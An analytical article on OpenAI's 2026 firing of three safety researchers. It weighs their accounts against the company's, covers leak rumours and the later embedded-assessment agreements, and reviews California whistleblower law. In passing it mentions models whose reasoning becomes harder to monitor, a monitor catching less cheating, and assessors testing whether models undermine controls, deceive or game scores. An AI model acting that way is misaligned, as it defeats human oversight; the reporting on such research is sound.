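In a post on X, which NPR quotes, Balesni wrote that OpenAI explained his dismissal on a call, saying it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied it: "I never shared company IP." The News International gives the same reason, but follows his post too closely to count as separate confirmation. OpenAI has not published its own version of the call.

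He writes that he was fired for talking too much to safety organisations, and that he thought OpenAI was hinting at a leak. If he remembers the call accurately, the company may never have accused him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. "Too much" also suggests that OpenAI accepted some contact. It may have objected to how often he spoke to these organisations, how many he spoke to, or what he told them.

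Intellectual property is also a narrower term than "sensitive information", the phrase OpenAI used in its public statements. An account of a disagreement among executives could be highly sensitive without being intellectual property in any ordinary sense. But OpenAI sometimes uses the term broadly. It cited intellectual property when it limited how many passages of its agents' reasoning METR could print. So Balesni and OpenAI could disagree about whether a given page contained intellectual property.

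Korbak says OpenAI complained about METR, while Balesni's post refers to "organizations" in the plural. METR may have been one of them, since Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings. Nobody has publicly identified any others.

### Commitments between competitors

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues defend another part of Balesni's job, "stewarding cross-company work on commitments to prevent loss of monitorability". Such commitments would be promises by several AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people can no longer follow. Korbak and colleagues don't name the other companies or describe how far the talks had got.

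No company wants to make such a promise alone, so the companies would have to agree on terms, starting with which designs the promise covers. If the definition were vague, a company could claim that its new model fell outside it, but a precise definition could reveal what the company proposing it had been building. They would then need a test of whether people can still follow a model's reasoning, and the most useful results would come from unreleased models, which companies guard most closely. Each company would also want a way to check that the others were keeping the promise.

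Korbak and colleagues argue that the effort "can only succeed through extensive communication with external parties". The argument is convincing on the need for communication, because nobody can negotiate with a rival without talking to it. But it doesn't establish how much technical detail the talks required, or whether Balesni had to supply documents about OpenAI's own work.

The letter's defence concerns work with other companies, but Balesni says OpenAI objected to his contact with safety organisations. A safety organisation could have taken part in the cross-company work, perhaps by designing a test or collecting results that the companies did not want to show one another, and "external parties" is broad enough to include it. But neither the letter nor the part of his post that NPR quotes makes that connection. If the two sets of contacts were separate, much of the letter's defence does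 not address his complaint.

Since OpenAI has endorsed an industry-wide commitment, any dispute about Balesni's project is over how he pursued it.

### Permission, supervision and "sensitive details"

According to the letter, Balesni worked "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the company's top executives) and understood that senior people supported him. If so, it is hard to argue that he hid the project from OpenAI. The claim is plausible, since the company's chief scientist had publicly warned against a race into designs that can't be monitored. But an executive can favour an agreement between companies without approving every document an employee sends to one of them. The three claim senior support for "this work", but they don't claim that anyone senior approved the materials.

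Balesni also "checked in with his reporting line", the managers above him. This could mean that a manager read and cleared each document before it went out, in which case OpenAI would have trouble blaming Balesni alone for the contents. It could also mean that Balesni only mentioned the talks at a weekly meeting, so a manager knew about the contact but perhaps not what he was sharing.

The most specific part of the defence is that Balesni "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". This confirms that he shared materials and implies that some had contained sensitive details. Korbak and colleagues don't say who decided what counted as sensitive. They mention no reviewer, written standard or legal check, so the decision may have been his own.

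That matters because people can agree on what a document says and still disagree about whether it is safe to send. Suppose an engineer has an internal note that gives a new model design's code name, explains how the design works and reports that it cuts running costs by a third. The note also warns that a monitoring program now catches only half as many cases of cheating as before. Before sending the note to someone at a rival company, she deletes the code name, the explanation and the cost figure, leaving only the warning.

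She sent the note only to give the warning, which she thinks is harmless. Her employer may think the warning gave away the most valuable fact in the note, that the company has built and tested such a design. If the rival was unsure whether the approach was worth trying, it now has a strong hint.

Something similar could have happened between Balesni and OpenAI. He and the company could both have been sincere, he in believing that he had removed the sensitive details and the company in believing that he had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI could also have thought he was "speaking too much" without being able to point to a single serious leak, because a listener may be able to work out a good deal from ten conversations that each reveal a little. Nothing public shows what his materials contained, so this is only one way to reconcile the two accounts.

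Documents should make this part of the dispute easier to check than Korbak's conversations with METR. Comparing Balesni's originals with the versions he sent would show exactly what he removed. The recipients may still have copies, which OpenAI does not control. Messages to his managers would show what they knew beforehand, and calendars or minutes could confirm his discussions with board members. Neither side has published any of these records. Publishing the documents might spread the details OpenAI wants to protect, but an independent reviewer could compare the versions in confidence.

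### How Wang came to open the email

Wang wrote on X that OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email, according to NPR. Forlini also reports this as the reason OpenAI gave her. Both reports rely on Wang's posts. The fullest account is in the letter she signed.

Wang's account of what happened begins with delegated access, which lets one person open another's mailbox, usually through their own login and without the other's password. Assistants and recruiters often need it to arrange interviews or answer candidates. Each later step in Wang's account should have left some trace, although how much depends on which email system OpenAI used and what it recorded.

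| Step in Wang's account | Record that may exist | What would count against her |
|---|---|---|
| She received access to the executive's email for recruiting, with permission | The mailbox settings and any message granting permission | The permission did not cover what she could see |
| She no longer needed the access and asked for its removal | A support ticket, email or chat message | She made no request before she opened the email |
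| IT did not remove it, and she could not remove it or log out herself | The history of the ticket and the settings of her account | She had a simple way to disconnect the mailbox |
| Her inbox mixed the executive's emails with her own and did not distinguish them | The display settings, which a technician could reproduce | The program clearly labelled the executive's emails |
| She clicked on a sensitive email by accident | A log of which messages her account opened | She searched for the email, opened several, or copied or forwarded one |
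| She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access | Her messages to both, with the times | She waited much longer, or wrote only after someone had noticed |

OpenAI should hold nearly all of these records, and Wang probably lost access to them when OpenAI fired her. Neither OpenAI nor Wang has published any of them. The executive, whom the letter does not name, and the IT staff who dealt with Wang's requests could confirm or contradict the last step from memory.

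Wang's prompt report counts in her favour. Someone secretly reading an executive's email would not usually tell the executive and ask IT to remove the access. They might if they feared that a log would expose them anyway, but that fear wouldn't explain a request to remove the access before the incident. Wang's first request to IT, if she made it, is therefore better evidence than her second.

The combined inbox is less clearly in her favor. It explains how she could click on the wrong email, but it also means she probably kept seeing the executive's messages, or at least their subject lines, after she no longer needed them. The letter gives no dates for any of this. Few people would blame her if IT overlooked her request for a few days. If the access lasted for months, OpenAI could fairly ask whether she had followed up, and she could fairly ask why nobody there had dealt with the request.

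Korbak and colleagues also do not say what the email was about or whether Wang read it once it was open. In their account, she does not share its contents with anyone. OpenAI has not publicly accused her by name of doing so.

OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once. If it meant that each of them had done so, the statement is hard to reconcile with a single accidental click by Wang. OpenAI would have to be counting other conduct against Wang or treating one episode as several violations, for example by counting the continued access separately from the opened email. There is no contradiction if it meant that the three had committed several violations between them. NPR paraphrases the statement without giving its exact wording, so it is unclear which OpenAI meant.

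If Wang's account is complete, dismissal seems a harsh response to a mistake that she reported herself and that an IT failure had made possible. She wrote on X that the reasons OpenAI gave the three "are simply not adding up". That might be because the email was not the real reason for her dismissal, or because her account leaves something out. The access log and her first request to IT would do much to show whether her account is accurate.

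### Accessing, handling and sharing

OpenAI's statement on 1 October is compatible with Wang's account, unlike much of the early coverage. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a summary of that coverage, quotes the company's reference to policies on "accessing" as well as "handling" information. A person can break a rule on access just by opening something, even if nobody else learns what it contained.

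Wang's case, as she tells it, is mainly about accessing information, while Balesni's is about handling it. OpenAI used the word "accessing" a week before Wang said publicly that her dismissal concerned an inbox. This modestly supports her claim about the reason she was given, but not her claim that she opened the email by accident. In its note of 9 October, OpenAI mentioned only "handling sensitive information", which fits her case less well.

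Several news organisations reported that all three had allegedly shared secrets with outsiders. On the day the story broke, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* that two safety researchers and a programme manager had allegedly given sensitive details to an outside testing group. Wang is evidently the programme manager, but the reason she reports for her firing doesn't involve an outside group. The Journal's sources may have known of an allegation that OpenAI did not put to her, but it seems more likely that a description of one or two of the cases was applied to all three.

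Wang barely distinguishes the cases in her own post. She warned OpenAI's staff that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next, "without being told why". But by her account, OpenAI did give her a reason, and it was unrelated to such groups, so her warning makes sense only if she thinks the email was an excuse.

NPR reports that OpenAI said the mishandling of information went beyond the three's work with an outside evaluation group. That could include Wang's access to the inbox and perhaps Balesni's dealings with other companies. The statement also implies that some of the alleged mishandling happened during work with an evaluator. It is therefore closer to Korbak's account than OpenAI's remarks to Fortune were, although OpenAI still did not name METR or attribute any specific act to any of the three.

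In its reported replies, OpenAI does not discuss Balesni's edited materials or Wang's requests to IT, although it had time to answer their explanations. NPR reports that an unnamed research leader wrote in the memo to staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the three former employees' recommendations, so the leader had probably read the letter before the public did.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's public position appeared unchanged. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), published on 23 October, still cited the company's 9 October statement. In his post, Balesni had invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not. If OpenAI has since written to them privately, neither side has made that public.

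## The undisclosed breach of trust and the rumours around it

On 9 October OpenAI made a further allegation against the three researchers. It wrote on X that its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The News International and CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) both reported the allegation, with OpenAI as their only source for it.

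### Omitted, understated or never raised

The breach of trust may involve conduct that the letter leaves out. If so, the three would have given the company's oversight bodies an incomplete account. How badly that reflects on them depends on what they knew. If OpenAI had told them it objected to something and they left it out, they misled their readers. But they might also have thought the matter trivial, or been unable to describe it publicly without revealing confidential information.

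OpenAI may instead mean conduct that the letter describes too mildly, in which case the two sides disagree about how serious the same events were. Balesni's edited documents might have revealed more than he realised, or Korbak might have told METR more than the letter suggests. This reading fits Wang's email less well, because "uncovered" is an odd word for something she says she reported within minutes, unless investigators found more in the mailbox logs than she had told them.

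The three could also have left the matter out of their letter because nobody had asked them about it. In that case, OpenAI relied on a finding they had no chance to contest, and its investigation would be partly at fault. So the word "beyond" does not by itself show that the researchers hid anything. A record of any questions investigators asked each of them would show what the three knew about OpenAI's concerns when they wrote the letter.

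It is also unclear whether all three took part in the further breach. In the same sentence, OpenAI stood by "the decision to not continue their employment", which covers all three, but it could have written this even if only one of them had committed the breach. News coverage tended to leave out this uncertainty. For example, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites CNBC, reports that OpenAI said the three had committed the breach.

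### The article about Astra

One rumour concerns a leak to the press. The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* on 1 September, a month before the dismissals became public. The article reported that a new technique had improved the forthcoming Astra model's performance but would make less of the model's thinking visible.

The technique, recurrent depth, lets a model run its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so it can do more of the work without leaving text to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's description of a model that can "operate outside of the sequential thinking" typical of reasoning models.

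The Information had evidently spoken to people with inside knowledge. A Chinese summary of its article, 智东西's *突发：OpenAI Astra模型被曝安全风险* (2026), reports them as saying that the technique raised performance and cut costs but made abnormal behaviour harder to spot. It also mentions concern inside OpenAI. Korbak had studied why the Astra models were harder to monitor, and Balesni was working on commitments to prevent this kind of change, so colleagues might understandably have suspected them of being sources. But many other people at OpenAI must have known something about the design of its next major model.

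Korbak, Balesni and Wang write that they were not the source of the leak, do not know who was, and had no reason to leak, because the article "undermined our own work on cross-company limits" on models that people cannot monitor.

They don't explain how, but one likely way is that it publicized what a company would give up by accepting such limits. 智东西 relays a developer's estimate that a recurrent-depth model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, could match a conventional model with 13.8 trillion. A rival that believed this would have found it harder to accept the limits. The article could also have made OpenAI's executives more nervous about letting employees discuss model designs with other companies.

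Yet the publicity also put pressure on OpenAI. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety there, commented that if the report was true, the company seemed to have touched one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI's chief scientist had said the company was committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable. Someone who wanted limits on such designs might have welcomed both reactions, so the researchers' argument about motive helps them a little but could not clear them on its own.

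The denial is firm and covers all three. The Information's reporters could confirm it, but journalists rarely discuss their sources. In its public statements, as reported, OpenAI has neither accused the three of this leak nor accepted the denial.

### The board-level memo

The public knows of the other rumour in the letter mainly from the people it concerns. Korbak and colleagues write that they are worried by rumours, "including allegations about a shared board-level memo". "Board-level" could describe a memo written for OpenAI's board, by one of its members or about its business. "Shared" presumably means somebody passed it to a person who should not have had it. The letter does not give the memo's subject, author or date, or name anyone who received it.

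The three respond to this rumour less firmly than to the one about The Information. They write that nobody raised the allegation with them and that it rests on "what we believe is a mistaken assumption", but they do not say that they never shared such a memo.

The difference in wording may mean little. The three could flatly deny speaking to a newspaper if they had not spoken to one, but they may not have known exactly which document their former colleagues had in mind. Still, they must have had some idea of the assumption to call it mistaken, and they chose not to explain it. If the memo was confidential, explaining it in a public letter might have got them into further trouble.

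The three took the rumour to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and might well know whether one of the board's papers had gone astray. This makes it less likely that they were bluffing, though they could have misunderstood what the rumour was about.

If the memo is the undisclosed breach, OpenAI could call its investigation thorough only if it thought it could establish what happened from documents, without hearing from the people involved.

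### Information about OpenAI's infrastructure

The letter mentions both the article and the memo, so it is slightly awkward to describe either as "beyond what's outlined" there. OpenAI could still have meant one of them, since an act that the researchers deny goes beyond what they admit. But the letter does not mention the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, and Nolan relays a Bloomberg report from 1 October that some of the information under investigation concerned it. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

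The word "architecture" makes it easy to confuse Bloomberg's report with the rumour about Astra. A model's architecture is its internal design, including features such as recurrent depth. The architecture of a company's infrastructure is the arrangement of computers, networks and software on which it builds and runs its models. If Bloomberg's wording is exact, its report does not support the theory that the three leaked the Astra story. But a source who spoke loosely could have confused the two kinds of architecture.

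Bloomberg published its report more than a week before OpenAI alleged a further breach, so the report can't have been written to explain that allegation. If the information was part of what Korbak told METR, the letter covers his contact with METR but not the content that OpenAI objected to. The information might equally have gone to someone the letter doesn't mention, or to nobody outside the company.

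The amount of early coverage does little to help judge these explanations, because the articles by TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt listed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026) were all based on the Wall Street Journal's story. According to Gizmodo, the Journal had relied on anonymous sources to identify the three researchers. By 11 October, when Bot Mutiny summarised both sides again, the researchers had denied wrongdoing and OpenAI had replied by citing a "significant breach of trust". Neither response confirmed or ruled out any of the three explanations.

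### Why OpenAI might withhold the details, and what that costs

An employer can have good reasons to keep such details private. A full account might expose people who have done nothing wrong, such as the executive whose email Wang opened or colleagues who gave evidence. The three might also sue for defamation if OpenAI published a specific accusation it could not prove. OpenAI had regulators to consider too. Nolan reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the week of the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks.

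OpenAI may also need to protect the information itself. Announcing that an employee had leaked the use of recurrent depth in Astra would confirm the story. Describing what somebody had revealed about its infrastructure might help someone else break in. A competitor could work out where to look even from the date and recipient of a message.

These are better reasons for keeping the details from the public than for keeping them from the three. Telling an employee privately what she had done wrong would reveal no secret to her if she had really done it. The legal risk would remain, because she could use a private letter in court. But Balesni had asked for specific concerns in writing, and OpenAI could have answered him privately.

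The need for discretion also does not explain why OpenAI mentioned a further breach at all, since it could have only repeated that the three had violated its policies. But the three had just published their own account of the firings, and their former colleagues were reading it. If OpenAI knew of something serious that the account left out, it had to either let a misleading story stand or make an accusation it could not explain.

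Much of the harm from that choice falls on the three. Wang can explain how she came to open an email, and Balesni can explain how he edited his documents, but neither can answer a charge that nobody has described. If OpenAI means only one of them, the other two remain under suspicion and can't clear themselves without casting more suspicion on the third.

Outsiders cannot check the charge either. Nolan reports that days before OpenAI alleged the further breach, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, was withholding judgement because he did not know what the employees had shared or with whom. But Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and asked, "What are they hiding?" An AI-generated summary at the top of The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) described the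 violations as particularly involving work with an external evaluation organisation, although OpenAI's first statement had not mentioned one.

An earlier case at OpenAI suggests how much the details can matter. In 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* broke the news of other dismissals. The ally was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, which the co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped to lead. *openai 8 the right to warn* summarises Aschenbrenner's later account, in which the alleged leak was a brainstorming memo that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential information.

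By this account, the only confidential content that OpenAI pointed to was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2027–2028, a timescale that was already part of his team's public mission. OpenAI also complained that he had been unforthcoming because he could not remember who had received the memo, although the company could have looked this up in the document. The summary's author had seen no denials of these claims, but they come only from the man who was dismissed.

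Most people who read only that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner for "alleged leaking" probably imagined something worse than what he describes. The "significant breach of trust" in 2026 could also be less serious than it sounds, but the phrase is so vague that the conduct could be just as serious.

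## Were the stated reasons a pretext?

A stated reason for a dismissal is a pretext if it hides the real one, even if the stated reason is true. For example, a bus company might fire a driver for arriving ten minutes late when she really was late, but its real reason is that she keeps reporting faulty brakes. An employer that fires someone because it sincerely but wrongly believes they leaked a document has made a mistake, but its stated reason is not a pretext. So even a complete record of what Korbak, Balesni and Wang did would not establish why OpenAI fired them.

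### What the three have alleged

The letter uses the word "pretext" once, when Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI not to use their dismissal as "a pretext for stepping away from those partnerships", meaning its work with outside safety auditors. The word expresses a worry about what the company might do next and does not refer to the reasons for the firings.

Two of the three suggest in their own posts that OpenAI had another reason. Balesni attributes the firings to their "prioritizing safety" over the company's short-term interests, Chan reports. Wang wrote of "suspicious circumstances" and urged OpenAI's employees to take a stand against "this kind of maneuver", according to Forlini. In the remarks that both reporters quote, Korbak disputes the reason he was given but does not suggest another.

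On 9 October NPR reported that the three "alleged that OpenAI fired them last week over pretexts". "Pretexts" is NPR's own word. It fairly summarizes what Balesni and Wang seem to think, but it isn't used for OpenAI's reasons in the letter or in the widely quoted parts of their posts.

NPR describes suspicions that OpenAI punished the three for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them it objected to their dealings with METR or other safety organisations. If that was the true motive, the company didn't hide it from them, and the dispute is over whether it was a good reason. The suspicion of a pretext fits Wang's case best, because the reason she reports involves an executive's email and has nothing to do with safety work.

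### The case from circumstances

No message or witness has come to light that shows a hidden motive, so the case for a pretext rests on inference. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The three wanted things that could slow OpenAI down or embarrass it, such as close outside scrutiny and limits on models that people cannot monitor.
2. OpenAI dismissed them soon after the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.
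3. It gave its reasons orally, withheld the details and objected to conduct that the three say was normal a month earlier.
4. All three worked on safety.
5. A hidden motive explains these facts better than a genuine breach of the rules does.

Most of the disagreement is about the last step, which holds only if a company with an honest reason would probably have behaved differently.

OpenAI fired the three about five weeks after METR published its report. That timing is consistent with retaliation, but the investigation also gave outsiders an unusual amount of confidential material, which made real breaches of the rules more likely that summer. Another possible innocent explanation is that OpenAI searched its employees' messages after the leak behind The Information's 1 September article about the Astra model, and came across something unrelated.

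It would help to know when and why OpenAI opened its inquiry. The company's account would be more plausible if a security alert or the search for The Information's source prompted it, and the researchers' account would be more plausible if it began just after Balesni and Korbak posted their criticisms on 10 and 11 September. The timing would provide little evidence about Wang's firing, because the letter does not describe her as having any part in the METR investigation.

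Korbak says OpenAI told him its reason only verbally and then refused to elaborate. Employers often avoid giving written reasons because a former employee can use them in court, so this counts against OpenAI only if it usually explains firings in writing. For example, its silence towards the three would look deliberate if an engineer fired for copying source code had received a letter listing the files he took. If nobody gets such a letter, OpenAI treated the three as poorly as everyone else it fires.

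The claim about changing norms is harder to assess. Korbak and colleagues say that if "conduct that was considered normal last month" is now grounds for dismissal, nobody at OpenAI knows where the line is. OpenAI could answer that the line never moved. In June 2024 Joshua Achiam, who worked there, wrote that employees of leading AI companies had always been free to worry about the technology in public, with "just one red line: don't break trust". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *OpenAI #8*, an issue of his AI newsletter, but doubts that there was only one line.

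Achiam's rule closely resembles the explanation OpenAI gave in 2026, which suggests the company did not invent that explanation for this case. But the rule does little to clarify what counts as breaking trust when the company has asked an employee to share confidential material.

The most useful comparison would be with colleagues who did similar things. METR's investigators spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers, so the company could compare their disclosures with Korbak's. Balesni's case should be compared with those of other employees who sent edited documents to outsiders, and Wang's with that of an assistant or recruiter who opened the wrong email. If OpenAI only reminded those people of the rules, it would have to explain why it fired these three. It would also have to show that it had looked equally hard at everyone, since a search of only its critics' messages would miss breaches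 by other employees.

The fact that all three worked on safety is weaker evidence of a pretext than it may seem. Safety staff are the ones who deal with outside evaluators, so any crackdown on what evaluators learn would fall mainly on them. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had also signed the July letter on pacing, which supported the same cause, and OpenAI did not dismiss them all. However, the three were more prominent than most of those who signed, and Wang had coined the term. Her dismissal is also the hardest to explain by contact with evaluators, because anyone with access to another person's mailbox can open the wrong email, whether or not they work with evaluators.

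OpenAI rejects the suggestion that its stated reasons were a pretext. In its note of 9 October, it praised Korbak, Balesni and Wang for challenging ideas and agreed with them on monitorability. It also told NPR that it had not abandoned its commitment to safety.

This agreement makes it less likely that OpenAI fired the three for their opinions, but they and the company could still have clashed over how to act on those opinions. A company can favour readable reasoning in general and still find research like Korbak's on the Astra models inconvenient when it wants to use a new design. That is a possible motive, but nothing public shows that OpenAI acted on it.

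### The promise to outside evaluators

The fear that OpenAI would use the firings to cut back outside audits can be checked against later events. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would become embedded assessors. The main sources for the terms are OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the four arrangements and quotes further terms.

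| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the two sides have provisionally agreed on a second project, about monitoring |
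| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of scores | Six weeks from early December, without payment; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports. It can even ask Apollo to cut the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups may tell readers how the cuts affected their conclusions. OpenAI can also request a delay before publication. Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee an uncut version of its findings, and can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

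The rules on talking to employees are the most relevant to the firings. OpenAI approves in advance which of its staff may talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, NPR reports. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. If rules this precise had applied in July, it would be much easier to judge whether Korbak broke one.

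Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. She said none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and calls METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire good choices, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

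OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

Whether the researchers' fear came true depends on what METR's current access is compared with. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. In the summer METR could study only agreed material from a single incident, and it can now look for problems across a whole training run. But this access is narrow compared with what Altman promised.

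The firings may have nothing to do with that shortfall. On 22 September, at least six days before it dismissed the three, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI therefore wanted some control over publication before the dispute began.

The agreements are decent evidence that OpenAI did not fire the three to get rid of METR or of outside evaluation altogether, since a company with that aim would be unlikely to announce four such partnerships within seven weeks. The evidence is not conclusive, because by November OpenAI had other reasons to go ahead. Altman had made his promise publicly, and the letter had drawn attention to it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also presented the agreements as fulfilling commitments it had made under a White House accord.

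Other motives remain possible. OpenAI could welcome evaluators on its own terms and still want to fire employees it thought spoke to them too freely. It could also have objected to Balesni's attempt to get rival companies to accept common limits, which was not part of any of the four projects.

### Two earlier dismissals

In October OpenAI wrote that it had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it fired in 2024 over an alleged leak, says it dismissed him for raising concerns.

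By his account, the trouble began when he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its models and methods well enough against espionage, particularly by China. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board, and OpenAI's personnel department then gave him a formal warning. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also reports the warning. Company interviewers later asked him about his team's loyalty, and a team went through all his communications. OpenAI then fired him, mainly over the brainstorming memo he had shared with outsiders.

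Aschenbrenner says the company told him that the security memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning". If so, OpenAI admitted that it would not have fired him for the alleged leak alone. Korbak, Balesni and Wang have not reported a comparable admission in 2026. Mowshowitz wrote that if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, the leaking charge was "at best a pretext", but he warned readers that they had heard only one side.

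Outsiders could establish little. Silicon UK reported at the time that it was unclear what OpenAI had accused Aschenbrenner and a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking. Aschenbrenner turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he would not sign OpenAI's exit documents. This suggests he valued his freedom to speak, but it doesn't show that he was right about the company's motive.

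OpenAI had also complained that he discussed AI policy with outsiders. According to Mowshowitz's summary, several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such conversations were normal there. Similar statements from people who worked with METR or with other companies in 2026 would help test what Korbak and Balesni say about the norms.

Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, lost her job early in 2026 after opposing OpenAI's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to the American radio station KFGO.

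The order of events alone does not show that her opposition led to her dismissal, although headlines put the two side by side. If the accusation was false, someone might have invented it because of her views on sexual content or for an unrelated reason, or OpenAI might have believed it by mistake. Her account and the company's still conflict on whether the accusation was true, and there is no other evidence to settle it.

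Three disputes in less than three years don't necessarily show a pattern of firing critics, because the press is more likely to cover a dismissal when the person had criticised the company. If a firm dismissed twenty people for leaks, and newspapers wrote only about the four who had criticised its safety work, the firm would seem to fire only critics. Only OpenAI could disclose how many people it has dismissed and how many of them had criticised it.

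The cases also differ. OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking and Beiermeister of discrimination, and Wang says it fired her over access to an email. Proof that OpenAI had misled people about one of the earlier cases would make a pretext in 2026 more plausible, but it would not show what Korbak sent to METR or why Wang opened the email.

### Fear among the remaining staff

Korbak and colleagues write that dismissals like theirs "are chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. They wrote this after leaving, and they do not say how many former colleagues had told them they were afraid. Forlini describes a debate about the firings on social media and "inside the walls of OpenAI", so at least some employees were still willing to argue about them. Employees who were afraid would probably have kept quiet, so the debate is weak evidence about them.

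Similar complaints predate the firings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people there who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. His account is hard to reconcile with the letter's description of a culture that was open until the week of the dismissals, unless the culture had improved in between.

There is some sign that OpenAI employees had become more willing to sign open letters. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published a letter calling for a right to warn the public about risks. Four current OpenAI employees signed it, all anonymously, according to the list Mowshowitz reproduces. Two years later, 394 signed the letter on pacing, by Korbak and colleagues' count. The comparison is rough because the 2024 letter asked for protection for people who disclose confidential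 information, which was probably a riskier demand to support. A new open letter on a similar subject would show whether as many people are still willing to sign.

The rules OpenAI agreed with Apollo could discourage staff in another way. If an employee without advance approval wants to tell Apollo about a problem, OpenAI will hear of the approach before the employee and Apollo can discuss it fully. After the firings, that may be enough to deter people, even if OpenAI intends the rule only to protect confidential information.

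The assessors may be able to provide better evidence. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it could report whether it had trouble getting employees to talk. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's staff, or a count of internal safety reports before and after October, would be more direct. Either would have to be compared with figures from before the dismissals, because employees who are afraid to report problems can look much the same from outside as employees who have none to report.

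## What the law protects, and who could compel disclosure

In California, a job without a fixed term is normally "at will", which means either side can end it at any time and the employer doesn't need a good reason. So a company can lawfully fire an engineer because a manager wrongly believes he leaked a document. The main exceptions are when the employer has promised to fire people only for cause, or when it fires someone for a reason the law forbids, such as race, sex or retaliation for certain kinds of whistleblowing. The contracts that Korbak, Balesni and Wang had with OpenAI are not public.

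To win a whistleblowing case, the three would have to show that OpenAI fired them at least partly for a disclosure that the law protects. Proving that the company's stated reason was a pretext would not be enough. For example, if OpenAI's leaders fired Balesni because they disliked his attempt to get rival companies to accept common limits, and cited confidentiality as a pretext, that would not violate whistleblower law, which does not forbid firing someone over a disagreement about strategy.

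### The two California statutes

California's general whistleblower law, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), covers employees in every industry. The state's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protection for some staff at companies that train the most powerful AI models. OpenAI is clearly such a company. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by LawAI, where Charlie Bullock works, described OpenAI as the only publicly known "large frontier developer" as of 26 January.

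| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| Whom they can tell outside the company | A government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry | The California attorney general or a federal authority |
| Whom they can tell inside it | Someone with authority over them, or an employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem | Someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with that authority |
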